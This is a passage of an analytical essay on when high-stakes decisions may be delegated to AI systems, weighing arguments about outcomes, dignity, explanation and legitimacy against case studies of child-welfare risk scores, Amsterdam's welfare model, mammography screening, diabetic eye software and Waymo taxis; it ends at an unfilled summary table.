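The first premise sounds right because it brings to mind someone like a conscientious doctor, who cares about her patients, understands what they stand to lose and has to answer for her mistakes. The second premise is true only if the words mean less than that. The argument therefore uses the same words in two senses, and its conclusion doesn't follow. Using the weaker sense throughout would make the argument valid but the first premise implausible. On Floridi and Sanders's criteria, for example, the premise would justify giving high-stakes decisions to anything interactive, autonomous and adaptive,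 including a triage program that sorts patients badly.

Suppose a childcare agency lets only approved adults look after babies overnight. When it runs short of staff, it starts to count a capable 14-year-old as an "approved adult in the weaker sense" because she meets every condition except age. Parents can't tell from this label whether to leave a baby with her. They need to know why the agency required adults. If the only reason was that children can't sign its contract, her mother could sign instead. But if the agency wanted an adult there in case a baby stopped breathing, it has dropped a condition that mattered for the baby's safety.

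The argument works only if the conditions missing from the weaker sense were not what justified delegating to people. This is plausible for some tasks. A company that has a clerk work out its payroll wants correct sums, and her goodwill towards the staff matters little. It is less plausible when the clerk works in a welfare office. Suppose a claimant writes that she missed a deadline because her son was in intensive care, and the form has no box for this. The clerk can see that it matters, and the office was depending on her to see it, perhaps without ever having said so.

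The claim that meeting weaker criteria justifies delegation needs a separate defence for each task. Goodwill gives people a reason to take care when nobody is checking. Moral understanding lets them notice when following a rule would be cruel, and because they can be blamed, anyone they harm has someone to complain to. A defender could argue that a particular task never calls for these things, or that audits, staff with the power to make exceptions and a complaints office would supply them. In the second case, those safeguards justify the delegation, and calling the system "responsible" adds nothing to the argument. Since the weaker forms of trustworthiness are mostly reliability, a defender might as well argue from reliability directly.

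### The argument from outcomes

According to the argument from outcomes, people should delegate a decision to a system if it makes fewer or less harmful mistakes than the people it would replace. The system doesn't have to be trustworthy, responsible or even an agent, so the argument involves no equivocation on those terms.

The argument is common in the debate about autonomous weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has claimed that he could build a robot that fights more ethically than human soldiers do. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* supports him, arguing that such a robot need only perform better than the average soldier. It cites a survey from the Iraq War in which American troops admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and often didn't know what counted as one. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022)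 argues that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing these weapons, apart from cost and military advantage, and that any case for a ban has to outweigh them. *Robots and Respect* defends the intuition that something is wrong with autonomous targeting, but accepts that the case for using it in restricted domains is better than critics have usually admitted.

A fair comparison has to include what happens after a mistake. Suppose a welfare office decides 10,000 disability claims a year. Its staff get 5 percent of them wrong, and the office corrects 40 percent of those mistakes on appeal. A new system would get only 4 percent wrong, but its refusal letters don't give the basis for the decision. Few claimants could appeal effectively, so the office would correct only 10 percent of the system's mistakes. That would leave 360 wrong decisions uncorrected each year, compared with 300 under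 the staff.

| | Wrong decisions | Corrected on appeal | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| System | 400 | 40 | 360 |

The system makes 100 fewer mistakes than the staff but leaves 60 more claimants with a wrong decision. After appeals, 300 of the staff's mistakes remain, so the system does better only if the office corrects more than a quarter of its 400 mistakes. The office could also leave appeals as they are and improve the system, but it would have to bring the error rate below about 3.3 percent, which may well cost more than writing clearer letters.

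A wrong decision can also do harm before it is corrected. A claimant who wins her appeal after eight months may have lost her flat by then, so an office that cares about harm should consider how long each correction takes.

Now suppose the office improves its letters, and the correction rate for the system's mistakes rises to 40 percent. The system would then leave 240 claimants with a wrong decision, compared with 300 for the staff. But 1,000 of the claimants have conditions that come and go, such as some forms of multiple sclerosis, and the system was trained mainly on records of people whose health was stable. Half its mistakes concern these 1,000 people, whereas the staff's mistakes are spread evenly across all claimants.

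| | Uncorrected among the 1,000 with changing conditions | Uncorrected among the other 9,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 (3 percent) | 270 (3 percent) | 300 |
| System | 120 (12 percent) | 120 (1.3 percent) | 240 |

The system is better for most claimants and overall, but it makes a lasting mistake four times as likely for people whose condition comes and goes. If they were also worse at appealing, and the office corrected only 10 percent of the mistakes about them, 180 of them would be left with a wrong decision and the system's overall advantage would disappear. The argument from outcomes doesn't determine whether fewer lasting mistakes overall can make up for a worse result in one group. Someone who thinks they can't may still compare outcomes, but has to compare them for each group.

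Adding a person to an algorithmic decision process doesn't always improve the results. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, cite a study in which software classified suspected skin cancers better than dermatologists did, and the two together did better still. They also cite a study in which software detected lies better than people did, but became less accurate when people could overrule it. If only outcomes matter, a hospital should keep dermatologists involved in diagnosis, but an investigator should not overrule the lie-detection software.

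Some philosophers think that outcomes are not all that matters, and that it can be wrong to leave a decision to a system even if it never makes a mistake.

### Dignity and the weight of a decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that leaving high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade people even when experts would have decided the same way. She is mainly concerned with doctors, judges and others who already have duties to the people they decide about. Her argument depends on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which is the respect people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents, however little they have achieved.

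1. Someone whose role gives her duties to another person owes him recognition respect when she decides something that could change his life.
2. To show it, a moral agent has to endorse the decision as her own, aware of what it will mean for him. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system can't do this, because it isn't conscious of itself, has no emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability.
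4. A person who merely reports the system's output doesn't do it either.
5. Leaving such a decision to a system therefore denies him recognition respect, even if the decision is correct.

This differs from the worry about responsibility gaps, which usually begins with a harm that nobody can answer for. If an insurer's program correctly finds that a dying woman's policy doesn't cover a treatment, there may be no error to answer for. Susienka would still say that the woman deserves to hear the decision from a person who made it and appreciates what it means for her.

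The argument is more convincing about who endorses and communicates a decision than about who works it out. The insurer could let its program compare the policy with the woman's records, as long as a doctor then read the file, decided whether to agree with the program's result, and personally told the woman the decision. That would meet the second premise, and the program would only be advising. Susienka doubts that arrangements like this work well, because reviewers are under pressure to accept the system's output.

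Susienka also objects that systems judge people by statistics about others. She writes that she deserves "a judgment about my case", and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". The second claim is too strong. A doctor who recommends a drug because it helped 80 percent of patients in a trial is also using facts about other people, and those facts are useful evidence about her own patient. The better objection is that a system may leave out facts that make someone unlike the others. A doctor needs to notice if a patient is allergic to the drug, and a program could detect the allergy too if its developers had given it the patient's record.

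The argument also concerns the people who hand over decisions. Judges who have to apply a law to one defendant after another keep facing the question of whether the law is a good one. A judge who sends a third hungry shoplifter to prison may start to campaign against the rule that makes her do it, whereas a program could apply the rule ten thousand times without troubling anyone. Susienka draws on John Dewey, who thought that democracies start to break down when citizens no longer feel responsible for their society. This is a good reason for officials to keep deciding some cases themselves. It is less persuasive to a defendant, who may not want a judge to develop her moral judgment by deciding his case if she is more likely than the program to get his sentence wrong.

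Susienka accepts that there will be exceptions. People with long experience of biased courts might prefer an AI judge, and she would not necessarily stop them from having one. A slow human decision may also be worse than a quick automated one. She thinks people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should discuss which ones.

### Acting for the right reasons

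Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a related argument about weapons in 2015. They imagined a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule about whom he may attack but is unmoved by the harm he does. They thought that sending thousands of such soldiers to war would trouble most people, even if the soldiers made no mistakes, and that autonomous weapons would resemble these soldiers.

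1. Anyone who decides a matter of life and death ought to act for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon can't act for moral reasons at all.
3. There is therefore a moral reason not to let it make such decisions, even if it chooses targets as well as a good soldier would.

They allowed that other considerations could outweigh this reason, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. The argument has several critics, including Simpson, who considers it unsound (*Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, 2024).

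Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, points out that some real soldiers kill out of hatred or revenge. An autonomous weapon can't act for right or wrong reasons, and Young argues that this makes it preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act well. Only ideal soldiers would be better in this respect.

Young's reply also applies to offices. A claimant has a reason to choose a program with no likes or dislikes over an official who dislikes her accent. But if the program learned from that official's past decisions, it may turn down people with her accent just as often, even without the official's motive. The reply is therefore most useful where developers have checked for such patterns.

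It is also hard to explain why a machine's lack of reasons should matter to its victims. A shell fired from 20 miles away has no reasons either, and the gunner who fires it for a reason may know nothing about the people it kills. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters much morally whether a person or an autonomous weapon kills a soldier. They ask whether the objections to autonomous weapons apply equally to long-distance weapons that people guide.

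Engineers might try to make the second premise false. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots will certainly make mistakes, their designers should want them to interpret and respond to human blame. A robot that changed its behaviour when criticised would be easier to correct. But it might still treat blame only as a signal to do something else, as a sociopath might. Purves and his colleagues would want it to understand why killing a surrendering soldier is wrong.

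### The right to an explanation

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* bases an objection on what people need from institutions. In 2009, Washington, D.C., tried to improve its schools by introducing a model to evaluate teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its details were private. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why, and Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

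Vredenburgh argues that Bax's colleagues had a right to an explanation:

1. People have a right to a protection if it is needed to defend an important and widespread interest from a standing threat, at a tolerable cost.
2. People have such an interest in what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to tell decision-makers what matters to them, plan their lives around the rules and get mistakes put right.
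3. Opaque decisions threaten this interest in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them.
4. Explanations are needed to protect it, and their cost is tolerable.
5. People therefore have a right to explanations from such institutions.

The right covers two kinds of explanation. Suppose the welfare office refuses a claim because the claimant has supplied 11 months of medical records and the rules require 12. She would learn this from a causal explanation, and could apply again in a month. A normative explanation would give her the reason for the rule, perhaps that it excludes people with short illnesses. If her illness is permanent, she could then argue that the rule shouldn't apply to her. She needs both explanations even if the system never makes a mistake in applying the rules, because the rules themselves can be bad.

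Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reply in *No right to an explanation* that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. MINT, a research group with which they are affiliated, says in its notice *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025) that they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

A defender of this position could point out that claimants often have other protections. Auditors who compare thousands of decisions may find a mistake that no single claimant could detect, and an office could let people have a second decision without explaining the first. These are real alternatives, but they don't work equally well for everything in Vredenburgh's second premise. An audit may get a claimant's file corrected without her asking, but she can't learn from it what to do differently next year. For that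 she needs to know the rule and the facts that the office applied it to, which are usually easy to provide. A full account of how a complicated model weighed those facts is much harder to provide and may help her much less.

A right limited in this way would exclude some systems but not all. An office that could state the rules and show claimants their records could use an accurate program. It couldn't use a program whose developers had no idea which facts affected the result, at least for decisions that people can't avoid.

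### Legitimate authority

An accurate system might still lack the authority to impose its decisions. If a retired judge started trying burglars in her garage, she might be wise and careful, and her sentences might be better than the local court's. Nobody would have to serve them, because being right about a sentence doesn't give her the authority to impose it.

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that governing power has to meet a publicity requirement. As MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises it, people generally must be able to know about the power and challenge it if need be. The objection to opaque systems can be put like this:

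1. A government needs more than good results to have authority over people, because its power limits their freedom and places some people above others.
2. It has that authority only if the public can find out how it uses its power and can challenge that use.
3. When a government makes decisions with a system that nobody can adequately explain, the public can't do this.
4. The government therefore lacks proper authority for those decisions, even if they are correct.

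Vredenburgh discusses the explanations that institutions owe to the people subject to them. Lazar also considers everyone in whose name a government acts. A taxpayer who will never claim disability benefit still has a reason to want to know how the office decides who gets it.

A defender of automation might reply that a legislature can authorise almost any procedure. Courts in many countries accept verdicts from juries that give no reasons, and few people think this makes the verdicts illegitimate. But this comparison supports automation only a little, because a jury hears the evidence in public, a judge explains the law to it in open court, and anyone can read both. To authorise an opaque system on similar grounds, a legislature would at least have to publish what information the system uses, what its developers designed it to predict and how often it is wrong.

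MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues the opposite, that the values behind the rule of law require its automation. The idea has some appeal, since two people in the same situation ought to get the same decision, and tired or prejudiced officials often give them different ones. But the rule of law also requires rules to be public, because people can't obey a secret rule, however consistently it is applied. A published formula could provide both consistency and publicity, so on either view it has an advantage over an opaque model.

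### Whether officials meet the same standards

Human officials often fail to explain their decisions, to act for good reasons or to think about the person in front of them. Vredenburgh illustrates the horror of an unexplained decision with Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, in which human officials arrest and execute a man who never learns what he is accused of.

In Virginia, a risk score determines whether the form given to judges recommends an alternative to prison for people being sentenced for certain nonviolent felonies. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, discusses a study of these sentences by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, which found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than white defendants with the same risk score received. Judges had to justify sentences outside the state's guidelines, but the guidelines counted both following and ignoring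 the recommendation as compliant. No judge had to explain that choice, so the pattern came to light only when economists compared large numbers of cases.

The study shows that having a person decide each case doesn't guarantee that anyone can find out why they made that decision. Lumbroso cautions that it doesn't show that the tool widened the gap. Nobody knows whether requiring judges to give reasons would have narrowed it, since people can invent respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds.

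If officials fail a standard, an office could excuse machines from it or make the officials meet it. Excusing machines would be fair if the standard were impossible, but officials can explain their decisions. Lumbroso points out that in New Jersey, a judge who decides a civil case without a jury has to set out the facts and the law, and that the state's Supreme Court overturned an award because the judge hadn't explained how he arrived at the figure. An office that wants to replace unexplained human decisions could first require its staff to explain them, because it will learn little about either staff or system by comparing its staff at their worst with a system at its best.

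Some of the standards may still be too high for anybody. Suppose Marta, a benefits officer, stopped caring about claimants years ago and works only for her pension. She reads every file closely, listens to objections and corrects her mistakes, because otherwise she might lose her job. Her colleague Paul cares deeply about claimants, but he is so sure of his ability to judge character that he skims their files.

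Paul wrongs the people whose files he skims, but it is much harder to see how Marta wrongs anyone. A claimant who learned about the pension might like Marta less, but couldn't point to anything Marta owed her and failed to provide. If Marta wrongs no one, then requiring a good motive is too strict for ordinary official decisions, and a system's lack of motives isn't by itself a reason to keep it from making them.

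Susienka would probably object that whoever makes a life-changing decision should feel something about it. This objection is more plausible for some decisions than others. A judge who yawned while passing a life sentence would insult the defendant even if she had read every page of the case file, but a bored clerk who issues a parking permit doesn't wrong the applicant. Disability claims fall somewhere in between, and reasonable people could disagree about them.

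The comparison with Marta also supports using a system less than it seems to, because Marta understands what claimants tell her even though she lacks concern for them. When a woman writes that her son was in intensive care, Marta knows why that might excuse a missed deadline, even if she looks into it only to protect her pension. An office would lose little if it stopped requiring concern, but if it also stopped requiring understanding, it would need another way to handle letters that don't fit its form.

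### Delegation with conditions

People could safely delegate many decisions to a system under some conditions but not others. Dowding and Taylor offer an account of such delegation that doesn't require the system to be a moral agent. They draw on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study what happens when one person, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent. For example, someone who takes her car to a mechanic can't see everything he does, so he may do a poor job or charge for repairs the car didn't need. She could watch him all day, but then hiring him might save her no more time than fixing the car herself.

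An algorithm can be an imperfect agent in this sense. Its outputs may depart from what its user wants, even though it has no interests of its own and can't be lazy or greedy. For example, its developer may have designed it to favour the company's products, or it may have learned a bias by accident. The user often can't tell, because the company keeps the details secret, she lacks the training to follow them, or the calculation is too large for anyone to follow. Dowding and Taylor conclude that the remedy is mostly institutions that help people evaluate and choose between the available systems. An auditor can also inspect a simple program's code completely, which nobody can do with a mechanic's mind.

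The account suits a person who chooses a program to help with her own decisions. It suits the disability claimants less well, and Dowding and Taylor deliberately set such cases aside. The welfare office is the principal, so a system that served it perfectly might save money by refusing people who deserve help. The claimants didn't choose the system and can't switch to another. An institution that protects them has to do more than ensure that the system serves the office.

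Four conditions would give them some of that protection. The first is that the office can reverse the system's mistakes. If the system wrongly approves a claim, the office can stop the payments and may get some of the money back, but a claimant who is wrongly refused may lose her home. The office could let the system approve claims by itself and send everything else to its staff. If the system approved 7,000 of the 10,000 claims, this would still save the staff most of their work.

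Contestability means that a claimant can challenge a decision with some chance of success. It could raise the share of mistakes that the office corrects, which determines the result of the comparison in the first table. Lumbroso proposes that when people delegate to software agents, each consequential decision should come with a record of the circumstances that would have reversed it, in a form an outsider can test. The record for a refused claim might state that the claimant's savings were £4,000 above the limit, and that the system would have approved the claim without that excess. A reviewer with only this record would predict that removing the £4,000 would change the result and that changing the claimant's first name wouldn't. The office would then test both predictions by running the system again with each change.

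If the new name changed the result, something missing from the record might be affecting decisions. The change might also be random, so Lumbroso treats a failed prediction as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault. An office can't repeat a human decision this way, because Marta would remember the file. The test can't catch a mistake in the data, such as a stranger's savings in the claimant's file, so the claimant has to see the record as well.

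Limiting a system's scope means using it only for cases it handles well. If the office sent the 1,000 claimants with changing conditions to its staff and the other 9,000 to the system, 30 people in the smaller group and 120 in the larger would get wrong decisions. That total of 150 is better than the 240 wrong decisions the system would make alone or the 300 the staff would make, and neither group would do worse than before. This works only if the office can tell which group each claimant belongs in and keeps checking that the system's results for the 9,000 haven't changed.

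Finally, someone has to commit to answering for the decisions. Goetze, writing on the Blog of the APA, bases this duty on a relationship called "moral entanglement". Parents can't fully control their child, but people still expect them to apologise if the child breaks a window and to help mend it. Developers and office staff are entangled with a system in a similar way, because the system results from their professional work. The office would still have to name someone, because claimants need a person to contact.

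These conditions address some objections to accurate systems better than others. An office that met them could give claimants the explanations Vredenburgh asks for and, if it also published its rules and results, much of what Lazar requires. It could meet Susienka's demand only where a person really makes the decision, as with the refusals. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks every high-stakes decision must come from an agent acting for moral reasons, though Marta's case suggests that this standard is too strict for offices.

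In some situations the conditions can't all be met. A killing can't be reversed or appealed, so the case for letting a weapon choose human targets has to rest almost entirely on its making fewer mistakes than people do. An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles is easier to justify, since its targets aren't people and a sailor may have only seconds to react. Emergency medicine is a harder case because a wrong decision to withhold treatment may be irreversible, but so may the harm from waiting for a doctor to review it. If no doctor can arrive in time, a hospital may have good reason to follow an accurate program, provided it has tested the program on similar patients and has someone ready to explain to the family afterwards why it followed the program.

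## How scoring, diagnostic and driving systems measure up

The weaker accounts of trust and responsibility suggest four criteria for judging a system, none of which requires it to have a mind. The system should stay reliable when conditions change. Its function should serve the people it affects as well as the organisation that runs it. Someone should be able to find and correct its errors, and the people affected should be able to learn the reasons for a decision. Researchers have tested scoring tools, diagnostic software and driverless taxis on some of these criteria, with very different results.

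### Risk scores in child protection

The best evidence on whether people catch the Allegheny tool's mistakes comes from a technical fault. Early on, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so call screeners sometimes saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores staff should have seen, using data on 11,802 referrals where staff had a real choice.

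Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and only around 30 percent of the rest, so they were not simply following the screen. Investigators, who never see the score, then found that more than half of the underestimated cases they visited needed services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Staff did less well when the tool wrongly placed a family above the threshold for a "mandatory" investigation. They investigated 66 percent of all referrals labelled "mandatory" and still investigated 57 percent of those labelled wrongly, though the allegations themselves may have justified some of these investigations.

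The researchers suggest that screeners coped because they had access to the correct records and had learned the job before the tool existed. The study was retrospective, so the researchers couldn't vary these conditions to test that explanation. Screeners hired since then have never done the job without a score and might not do as well.

Anna Kawakami and colleagues studied screeners' experience of the tool in 2022. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that screeners had very little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable, and made a shared game of figuring it out. Some had seen a score change when they reran the tool with no obvious change in the inputs. The score also tended to rise with each new report about a family, which is a problem when separated parents keep reporting each other.

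Even when it works as designed, the tool separates families only moderately well. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool in another county, reports an AUC of 0.72 for the Allegheny model. This means that a child who was later removed from home would have a higher score than one who wasn't about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the scores were random.

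Caseworkers seem to treat such scores with caution. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of their discussions. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their view, they usually kept their view and attributed the difference to the algorithm's reliance on old records and lack of context. This protects families from bad scores but also limits the benefit of accurate ones.

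The findings on race seem to conflict. Allegheny County DHS reports that introducing the tool reduced the gap between Black and white investigation rates from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points among the highest-risk referrals. But *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites research that found the tool's recommendations racially biased, and found that staff reduced the bias by overriding them. These findings can both be true because the county compares staff who have the tool with staff who didn't, while the other research compares staff who have the tool with the tool alone. Together they support giving screeners the score but not replacing them with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues, however, found no significant change in racial disparities either way.

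The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says the tool is still in use. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a campaigning newsletter, reports that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the tool has been open since 2022 without public findings.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried much harder than most governments to make a scoring system fair. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, part of a 2025 investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. It used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding gender and ethnic background, and its calculations were designed to be easy to follow. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

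Amsterdam first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Engineers then changed how much weight each past case had in the training data, and most of this gap disappeared. The city stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than a member of staff could.

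From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The city shelved the project in November.

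Part of the problem was the training data, which came from past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas the city's staff had flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. Lighthouse Reports concluded that a higher threshold could easily have reduced the number of people flagged, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

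The city also had to decide what fairness meant. The table converts Lighthouse's figures for the original model into numbers per 1,000 applicants.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33 percent | 40 percent |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 44 percent | 26 percent |

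Among applicants with nothing to investigate, those who weren't Dutch were much more likely to be flagged. However, flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, narrowing one of these gaps tends to widen another. Correcting for nationality also made the model less fair to full-time parents.

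The evidence has limits. Data protection law stopped the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself, and it couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. The model also fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so nobody knows how staff would have handled the same applications. The model clearly failed the test of reliability in new conditions, but the city did well at correcting errors because it checked the results and stopped the pilot.

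### Failures of the institution

Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* notes that biased algorithms had already harmed innocent people in the Dutch welfare system. In the childcare benefits affair, which lasted until 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. One of its risk models was faulty because it used nationality as a factor. But institutional failures caused much of the damage, as officials demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits over small paperwork mistakes and dismissed their objections. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

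Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a much simpler calculation. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while she was unemployed. The government told people like her that they owed money and left them to prove otherwise. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that this method didn't comply with the law.

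The software did what its designers specified, so a more reliable program, or a clerk with a calculator, would have produced the same false debts. The fault lay with the officials who chose the rule and kept using it after people complained.

### Supporting radiologists

The evidence on breast screening is stronger because it includes a large randomised trial. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women, aged 40 to 74, either to this procedure or to one supported by AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial program scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

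The final results concern interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group.

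The researchers set out to show that the AI procedure was no worse, and they succeeded. The trial is weaker evidence for AusDoc's headline, which credits AI with cutting these cancers by 12 percent. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that screening with AI finds more cancers is better. Screening in the comparison group found 73.8 percent of cancers, according to epocrates. If it missed 93, it must have found about 262. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29 percent more, which would be about 338. It missed 82, so it would have found about 80 percent of the cancers in the AI group. Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer, and using AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

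Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. These results also don't show whether fewer women died, or how the program would perform in a country with different equipment or less experienced radiologists.

A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the program never cleared a woman by itself. But a real decision was delegated to it, because its score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and a woman with a low score lost her second reader. The trial shows that one radiologist with this program can do the work of two, but not that the program could work without a radiologist.

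### Diagnosis without a clinician

Some systems work without a clinician. In 2018, the United States Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness. A clinic assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year, without a doctor having to interpret the images.

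Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested software for detecting diabetic eye disease in 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and analysed the results for 819. They compared its output with the judgement of specialist graders who had more detailed images. The software detected about 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and cleared about 90 percent of the others. At those rates, if 100 out of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, it would miss 13 and send about 90 people to a specialist needlessly.

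Whether 13 missed cases is acceptable depends on what care patients would otherwise get. The software finds 87 cases that nobody would have found among patients who would never have seen an eye specialist, but it might be worse than their current care for those who already see a good specialist every year. The trial measured accuracy against expert graders, so it can't show whether patients kept more of their sight.

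Delegating to the system is easier to defend because its scope is narrow. It looks for one disease, returns no result if the photographs are too poor, and sends patients with a positive result to a doctor who can correct a false alarm. A missed case is more serious, although next year's test may catch it. The narrow scope also creates a risk, because a patient with a negative result may conclude that her eyes are healthy when she has glaucoma, which the software doesn't look for.

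### Driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had travelled 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives rounded figures.

| Crashes that involved | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
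|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 percent fewer |
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82 percent fewer |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 percent fewer |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 percent fewer |

The company built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since denser neighbourhoods usually have more crashes. It also raised the human figure for injury crashes, because the federal road safety agency estimates that 32 percent of them are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

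The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are better than a careful driver. Waymo acknowledges that it lacks the mileage data to make that comparison. But if careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as the benchmark, they would still have had about 29, compared with Waymo's three. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day or limit the comparison to newer vehicles, which tend to have better safety features.

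The figures have other limits. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo taxi and hits a tree, the crash doesn't count against Waymo unless something touched the taxi. Police records treat untouched human-driven cars the same way, so the comparison is consistent, but it may miss some of the harm both cause. The figures also combine deaths with serious injuries. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles is too few to establish much about deaths alone. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance.

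Waymo does the analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but companies have to report such crashes to the federal agency and anyone can download the data. A peer-reviewed comparison by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues also covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the comparison's main result as 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers. The later figures, which cover almost five times the distance, also show Waymo doing better than human drivers.

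If a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, crash statistics still count those miles as safe. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. The recall shows that the company can correct an error across its whole fleet, but local officials had to notice the error first.

### Why prediction is harder to check

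De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where people can in principle find out the truth, from predictions about what people will do, where some mistakes are unavoidable. For example, a biopsy can usually settle whether a mammogram shows cancer, but no test can show whether a parent will hurt a child next year.

The systems also differ in how quickly and reliably their developers learn about errors. When a driverless car hits something, its sensors record the collision and engineers can study what went wrong within hours. Breast screening is slower, since a missed cancer may take two years to appear, but doctors eventually diagnose most of the dangerous ones. The Allegheny tool's developers also wait two years, and then learn only whether a judge removed the child. If staff dismissed the report, abuse may have continued without anyone finding out. If they investigated and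 got the parents help, that help may have prevented the removal, making a sound prediction look like an error.

Driverless cars also have to predict behaviour, such as whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, but only a few seconds ahead. The car can also slow down until it is clear what the pedestrian is doing. A county can't wait two years to see whether a score was right before deciding how to protect a child.

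Researchers can test risk scores against outcomes in large groups. *The Number That Knocks* describes an Illinois tool that gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury. If those probabilities had been right, about 3,700 of the children would have died or been badly hurt, and people would have noticed harm on that scale. An individual score is much harder to refute. If a family with a 20 percent risk never harms a child, that is the outcome the score implied was most likely.

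### The four criteria applied

| System | Reliable in new conditions | Function serves those affected | Errors corrected | Reasons available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
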